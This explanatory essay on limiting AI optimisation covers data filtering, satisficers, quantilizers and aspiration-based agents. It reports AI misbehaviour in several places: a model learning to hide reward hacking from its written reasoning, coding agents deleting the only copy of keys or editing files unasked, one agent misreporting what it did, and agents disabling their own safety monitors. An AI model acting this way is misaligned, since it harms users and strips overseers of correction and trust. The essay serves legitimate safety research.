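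Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens from the training data, which damaged other abilities less than discarding whole documents. The method worked better on larger models. For the largest, a developer would need 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same level of medical skill as without filtering.

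This is good evidence that developers can separate knowledge of one subject from general ability, but weaker evidence that they can do the same with dangerous thinking. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage that contained the answer, it used the passage well. The model could reason about the facts once it had them, as Yudkowsky's argument about cars would predict. An AGI that can search the internet or run experiments could look for the missing facts itself.

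O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. Knowledge of how people think seems closer to a tendency, since nearly everything people write contains some of it, so a filter that removed it would leave very little to train on. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest instead training an AI in a computer-generated virtual world, where it would be less likely to learn about people. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that it is still unclear when models can learn dangerous abilities from innocuous data.

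Training a thought away after the AI has learned to think it seems to work much worse. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task, in a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61 per cent, while features of its solutions associated with hacking rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

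In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, so the training pressure on the reasoning was probably what made the model stop mentioning them in the first run. That first run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. It also concerned reward hacking, not searches across every domain. But under the minimality principle, dangerous searches should be both rare and visible to the programmers. If developers train against the searches they can see, the number they see could fall to almost nothing while the AI runs as many as before.

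### What AI mathematics shows

Mathematics is the most promising subject for a powerful AI that thinks about little else. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a superhuman theorem-prover without goals in the world would plausibly be much easier to build than a safe AI for most other work. He was fairly relaxed about a dim AGI trained only on subjects like mathematics, but more worried about one at Einstein's level. He also warned that human mathematicians reuse the reasoning their ancestors applied to stone tools and to one another, so an AI that learned to prove deep theorems might also learn reasoning that applies outside mathematics.

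By late 2026 AI had settled several famous open questions in mathematics and had not taken over the world. This fits Ngo's expectation that great ability in mathematics can arrive before an AI decides to seize power. It does not show that an AI can have this ability without other abilities, because many of the year's best-known results came from general models, built by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that also write software and talk to people, unlike Yudkowsky's narrow prover.

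The proofs also don't show that deep mathematics needs a general system. The companies already had general models and had little reason to build one that did only mathematics. A better test would be to train a large model on mathematics alone and see how far it gets. If it proved theorems of similar depth, researchers could measure how much extra training it needed to become good at predicting and persuading people. Yudkowsky's argument suggests that it would need little, while Ngo's suggests that it would need a lot.

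## How hard the AI should try

Keeping an AI to a few subjects does not limit how hard it searches within them. Suppose the AI that needs a resin for the brain scanner thinks only about chemistry, but keeps testing molecules in its model until one gets a perfect score. A long enough search will probably find a molecule that scores perfectly only because the model contains an error. An AI that searches very little can still be dangerous. One that writes memos to ministers might stop at the first memo that is persuasive enough, but it would still be manipulating people. Under the minimality principle, an AI should therefore limit both the subjects it thinks about and how far it searches.

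### Filling a cauldron

A goal is taskish if an AI can fully meet it in a bounded space and time with bounded effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* shows how hard it is to write such a goal, using a scene from Disney. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick is an AI that maximises expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise.

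This goal looks taskish because it concerns one cauldron, has a deadline, and gives no outcome a higher score than a full cauldron. But the broomstick can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or its memory may be faulty. Its expected utility is the probability that the cauldron is full. If that probability is 0.999, another bucket might raise it to 0.9995, and a second camera to 0.9996. Each addition gains less than the last, but the utility function has no penalty for effort, so the broomstick always prefers to do more.

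The broomstick can stop if its rule is to accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This makes it a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that meets a set standard. Filling the cauldron once and checking it might score 0.99, which is enough. However, flooding the workshop also scores above 0.95, and the rule doesn't favor either plan. The rule also doesn't stop the broomstick from destroying the world after 1 pm.

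The broomstick could also build a maximizer, a second AI that makes the probability of a full cauldron as high as possible. That would pass the threshold and might be less work than carrying water. Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains this weakness as a lack of reflective stability. A reflectively stable agent would not choose to replace its way of deciding with another, but a satisficer is as willing to build a maximizer as it is to build another satisficer.

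The same thing can happen on a smaller scale inside the AI. At many steps in its thinking, taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one, and a threshold for the final plan doesn't affect those steps. Even one subprocess that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible would make the whole system less taskish. Yudkowsky's 2022 list therefore applies the limit to every subtask. For example, the AI would look for ten members of a category instead of all of them, and spend at most five minutes searching for a strategy.

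### Painting one car pink

Mild optimization means settling for an adequate solution instead of searching for the best one. If somebody asks a mild AI to paint a car pink, it paints the car and stops. The request itself is taskish, meaning that the AI can complete it with limited effort. Low impact means that the AI should leave everything other than the car much as it was.

An AI can have any one of these properties and still behave badly. A low-impact AI might work relentlessly to reduce its side effects even slightly further, and so exploit any flaw in how its builders measured them. Yudkowsky's list gives the example of an AI that cures a patient's cancer and then makes sure the patient dies, because a survivor would go on affecting the world. A mild AI might happen on an easy plan that turns whole galaxies into pink cars. Arbital recommends combining mildness, low impact and a small,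 achievable goal, so that a flaw in one does less damage.

One commenter on LessWrong doubted that a harmless errand is easier to specify than human values. In the commenter's view, an agent's utility function is a natural concept that may have a fairly short mathematical definition, while "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is not, because so much depends on the word "undesirable". Yudkowsky replied that human values would be much harder to put into a dangerously intelligent system. Its builders would have to infer what people want in unfamiliar situations from data gathered at safe levels of intelligence, and the AI could fool the people who rated its behaviour.

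Another participant admitted that the errand might be harder in principle, but thought it could realistically succeed within a year or two of people learning to build AGI, and that a system with full human values could not. This is a good reason to try the errand first, though avoiding bad side effects may still require knowledge of people that a behaviorist AI lacks.

The same participant suggested avoiding the word "undesirable" by having the AI think only about a small volume of space, in which it would build the required machine. A critic answered that an AI working very hard on one cube and ignoring everything else would probably give off dangerous amounts of waste heat. The participant agreed that this would be frightening if the AI were as intelligent as physically possible, but had in mind one only slightly above human level, perhaps in Antarctica. People would watch for toxic waste,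 which the AI would not have designed to escape their notice. Limiting what the AI thinks about is therefore fairly safe only if its strength is limited too.

### Choosing at random from the good plans

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more exact form of mildness, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of them at random. With q = 0.01, the AI could draw 1,000 plans from the distribution and choose at random among the best ten. With q = 1 it only imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer limited to things the person might do.

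Discarding 99 per cent of the distribution makes each plan that remains 100 times as likely as before. In general, if the trusted distribution gives a plan the probability γ(a), the quantilizer gives it a probability Q(a) that satisfies

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

No event becomes more than 1/q times as likely either, because an event's probability is the sum of the contributions from the plans that could lead to it. The expected harm also grows by at most a factor of 1/q, whatever the harm is. Taylor showed that no other method gets more expected utility when no plan may become more than 1/q times as likely. The best an agent can do under that limit is to give the top plans as much probability as the limit allows until no probability is left, which is what a quantilizer does.

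*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely to be safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. Similarly, the operators don't need to be able to recognise a dangerous plan if such plans are rare in the distribution.

Quantilizing also makes some progress on reflective stability. If people very rarely respond to a task by building a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely build one. But this protection depends on what people ordinarily do, so it weakens as they hand more of their work to AI agents.

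With q = 0.01, the quantilizer can make an outcome at most 100 times as likely as it is among trusted actions. If one in a million trusted actions leads to disaster, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 choices. But if one in ten million would accomplish a pivotal act, the same limit lets the quantilizer succeed at most once in 100,000 choices, which makes it nearly useless for the task.

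A smaller q does not solve this. An even chance of success would require a q of at most one in five million, which could multiply the one-in-a-million risk of disaster by as much as five million. The upper bound on the probability of disaster would then be 5, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. The actual risk might be lower, since the ranking may put disastrous plans near the bottom. But if the operators could rely on the ranking to do that, they would have much less need for a quantilizer. Quantilizing a pivotal act therefore seems to require a trusted distribution in which success is already much more common than disaster.

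It might help to divide the act into small jobs that people often do well, such as designing a single part of the scanner. However, the limit applies separately to each choice. If an AI makes ten choices in a row with q = 0.01, a particular sequence can become 100<sup>10</sup> times as likely. For example, suppose a trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted distribution gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. No single trade can become more than twice as likely as before, but together the trades could form the code of a hostile AI.

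Choosing the whole sequence at once would restore the original limit, but the AI would have to evaluate complete plans in advance, and would need very many of them if q were small. MIRI acknowledged in its summary that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. How to train a quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of the research group Forethought.

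### Tests and alternatives

Carey (2019) points out in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that the strongest guarantee for quantilizers assumes that the effects missing from the AI's goal can be very bad but only moderately good. If there is no limit on how good or bad they can be, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but earned points for leaning forward, and an AI that maximised the points leaned over and fell.

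The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games, including the only one with a theoretical guarantee. This is decent evidence that choosing less aggressively avoids some bad solutions, but weak evidence that it improves on copying people.

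All of these methods need a trusted distribution, which builders would probably have to learn from examples. Developers of language models have done something similar by taking a model that only predicts text, training it to earn rewards, and limiting how far its behaviour may move from the original. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this can fail even if the people in the examples would never misbehave. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious imitation can't rule out that those people would do something new, especially something simple, and an agent seeking reward can exploit that uncertainty. More data helps very little, because simple events without precedent keep occurring.

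In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned rewards when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. Given enough freedom to depart from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. Even under a tighter limit, it used most of its freedom to move towards silence. That limit corresponds roughly to a quantilizer with q = 1/22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, so the teacher was probably behaving unlike the people the original model imitated, even though it had stayed fairly close to that model.

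One proposal is for the agent to consider every plausible model of the trusted people and give each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the agent can't take it. Where the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute this in practice. The agent should ask for help less often as it learns, but a pivotal act would probably involve many unfamiliar situations, so its requests might peak when its operators had the least time to respond.

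Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have tried to design agents that don't maximise. In their aspiration-based designs, such as the one in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the agent has a target to meet on average. If apples come in packs of three and the target is four, the agent can buy one pack with a probability of two thirds and two packs with a probability of one third. The agent can meet any target between the lowest and highest averages it could achieve. Many plans usually meet the same target, so the designers can choose among them based on safety.

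Meeting a target on average is not safe by itself. An agent could restore the Earth's average temperature "in expectation" by randomly causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. Similarly, a broomstick with a target of 0.95 could flood the workshop with a probability of about 95 per cent and otherwise do nothing. Heitzig and colleagues assume that the designers write the decision procedure by hand, while today's language models acquire theirs mostly through training.

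A more practical objection to mildness is that it makes the AI less capable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting the amount of optimisation would add too little safety for the performance lost, because it weakens all of an AI's planning. It describes limiting the planning horizon as an alternative. During training, developers would ignore any consequences that came after a set time, so the AI would have no incentive to learn elaborate schemes that bring benefits only later. It might still plan well over shorter periods. Builders following the minimality principle might accept a large loss of performance for safety, as long as the AI could still perform a pivotal act.

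### Agents that do more than people ask

Current AI agents sometimes do more than their task requires. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks. One task was to tidy a folder that held two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some passwords and keys. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords and keys.

Telling an agent exactly what it may touch helps a great deal. When Qu and colleagues removed such a statement from otherwise identical instructions, the agent Claude Code went from overstepping in 0 per cent of runs to 17.1 per cent. The software around the model also mattered. Agents that usually acted without asking overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs, while one designed to ask before continuing overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. The same model overstepped in 1.1 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending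 on which agent it was in.

These failures don't necessarily come from trying too hard. Deleting every file in a folder takes less thought than working out which ones matter, so a limit on effort might make that mistake more likely. Arbital warns of the same problem on a larger scale, where a mild AI could find an easy solution with enormous side effects. Asking people first works better here, but it takes their time.

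In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who only asked questions. The model Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek built it and then replied that it was feasible. Some of the changes affected only comments or documents, and overreach was generally mild across all the situations tested. In another situation, an explicit written rule stopped two of the models from overstepping, but Kimi K3 still overstepped in 13 of 100 sessions.

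It can be hard to tell whether an agent is merely overdoing its job. In October 2026, OpenAI said that two of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring during coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI said it did not know whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.
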